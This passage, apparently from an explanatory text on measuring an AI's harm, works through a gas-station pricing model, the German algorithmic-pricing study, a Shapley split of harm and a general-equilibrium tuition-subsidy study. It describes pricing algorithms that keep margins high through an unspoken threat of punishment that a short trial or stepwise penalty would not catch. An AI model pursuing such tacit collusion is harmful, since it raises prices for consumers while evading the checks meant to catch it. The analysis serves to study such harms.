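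One of the stations uses an algorithm. If it idles, its price might freeze, or the station might go back to an 8-cent margin that its manager used to charge. The algorithm's measured harm to drivers depends on both this choice and the assumption about the rival:

| Assumption about the rival | Harm if the price freezes | Harm if the manager's margin returns |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | €0 | €32 |
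| Fixed policies | €0 | €40 |
| Re-optimized policies | €32 | €40 |

If the manager returns to 8 cents and the rival's actions are replayed, the rival stays at 12 cents and sells only 200 liters, so drivers pay €88. Under the other two assumptions, the rival matches the lower price and drivers pay €80.

If the price freezes at 12 cents, a rival that keeps its actions or its policy has no price cut to match, so nothing changes. But a rival that knows the algorithm is idle can cut its margin to 8 cents without punishment. It then earns €64 instead of €60, and drivers pay €88 instead of €120. The algorithm harms drivers through a threat it never has to carry out, which deters price cuts just as the patrol robot deters burglary. Replaying the rival's actions or holding its policy fixed misses this harm.

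### German gas stations

German gas stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that stations with the software earned higher margins only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

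Stations don't announce that they use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed at least two such changes within four weeks. Stations that choose the software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether each station would, since a brand's decision shouldn't depend on the circumstances of a single station.

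The estimated size of the effect has changed between versions. In a 2020 draft, Assad estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. In a 2021 draft with the same title as the published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put the rise at 3.2 cents a liter, or about 38%, and found no change where only one of the two adopted. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarize the accepted paper, which they co-wrote, and give a rise of almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all adopted. They also put the average effect of adoption at about 15%, up from 9% in the drafts, after a change in how the researchers identified adopters. In every version the effect depends on all stations adopting, so we can rely on that finding more than on any particular percentage.

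Two other findings suggest that the algorithms affect competition instead of just predicting demand better. Margins didn't rise significantly at stations with no local rivals, although those stations would also benefit from better predictions. Where both stations had the software, each became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, although the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any software firm or gasoline brand.

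These figures are closer to re-optimized policies than to the other two assumptions. Managers and algorithms could change their strategies after a rival adopted the software, and the data include whatever they did. However, the data don't show which human managers chose new rules. They also end in December 2018, so some stations had little more than a year to adapt.

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so a month-long trial would probably have found no effect. A stepwise penalty that judges each price change on its own has the same weakness, because the algorithms raise margins through a strategy that takes them many months to learn.

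We can also use the study to estimate roughly what one algorithm contributes. Suppose both stations in a market have the software and margins are 3.2 cents higher as a result. If one station had never installed it, margins presumably wouldn't have risen, since they didn't rise in markets with a single adopter. Judged separately, each algorithm is then responsible for the whole 3.2 cents, and the two effects add up to 6.4 cents, twice the real increase. This method overcounts the harm here because both algorithms are necessary for it. It undercounted the harm when two copies of an AI each stood ready to buy all the medicine, because either copy was sufficient and so each had a measured harm of 0. The Shapley value gives each algorithm half the increase in margins, or 1.6 cents.

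This comparison covers the case where nobody installed the algorithm. If an algorithm instead runs for two years and then stops, its rival will already have learned to keep its prices high, and adoption data can't show how long those prices would last.

### A subsidy for college students

The largest gap between the assumptions comes from a study of education policy. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) estimates how much a $500 increase in US tuition subsidies, funded by a tax, would raise college enrollment. Economists usually answered such questions by comparing students who face different tuition fees and assuming that wages would stay the same. Under that assumption, enrollment rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46%, less than a tenth as much.

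The difference arises because new graduates compete with one another for jobs. As more people go to college, the wages of graduates fall relative to those of other workers, so college becomes less attractive. Students who foresee this enroll in smaller numbers. A simple equation gives an idea of how strong this feedback must be. If the subsidy alone would raise enrollment by 5.3%, and each 1% rise in enrollment discourages enough students to lower it by $k$%, the final increase $x$ satisfies

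$$x=5.3-kx,\qquad x=\frac{5.3}{1+k}.$$

To get 0.46, $k$ has to be about 10.5.

The 5.3% figure assumes that each student responds to the subsidy but that other students' choices don't affect what a degree is worth, which is close to replaying everyone else's actions. The 0.46% figure assumes re-optimized policies, and also that people correctly predict how everyone else's choices will change wages. When the researchers simulated myopic students, who don't foresee the change in wages, the short-run response was much closer to 5.3%. These students have something like a fixed policy, because they respond to lower graduate wages only once they see them.

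Both figures come from simulations of a model that the researchers fitted to the US economy of the mid-1980s. The large gap remained when they changed some of the assumptions, for example by letting tuition costs rise with enrollment. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1999), in *General Equilibrium Cost Benefit Analysis of Education and Tax Policies*, again found that the usual methods overestimate the response by an order of magnitude, but that result comes from further simulations by the same researchers, so it is not an independent test.

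In the model, the subsidy also affects people who don't change their behavior. About 44% of people would go to college with or without a much larger subsidy of $5,000. Lower graduate wages and higher taxes reduce their lifetime after-tax earnings by about $18,000, though the subsidy slightly more than makes up for this. About 53% would never go. They pay higher taxes but earn higher wages, since workers without degrees become scarcer, and these effects almost exactly cancel out. The subsidy also leads 0.3% of people not to go to college when they otherwise would have.

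This is a problem for anyone using apparently unaffected people to estimate what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a researcher compared the wages of people who changed their plans with the wages of people who didn't, the subsidy would have changed the comparison group's wages too. The same could happen if a company estimated its AI's effect by comparing customers who use it with customers who don't. The study of German gas stations partly avoids the problem by comparing separate local markets, but only to the extent that drivers don't cross between them.

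The fixed-wage estimate is still right for some questions. A $500 grant to one student doesn't change anyone's wages, so the usual methods describe its effect well, but the result doesn't extend to a nationwide grant. Similarly, a designer could reasonably hold everyone else's choices fixed when comparing an AI tutor that helps one applicant get into college with an idle tutor. If a million applicants use copies of the same tutor, the designer can't find the effect of switching them all off by multiplying the effect of one copy by a million.
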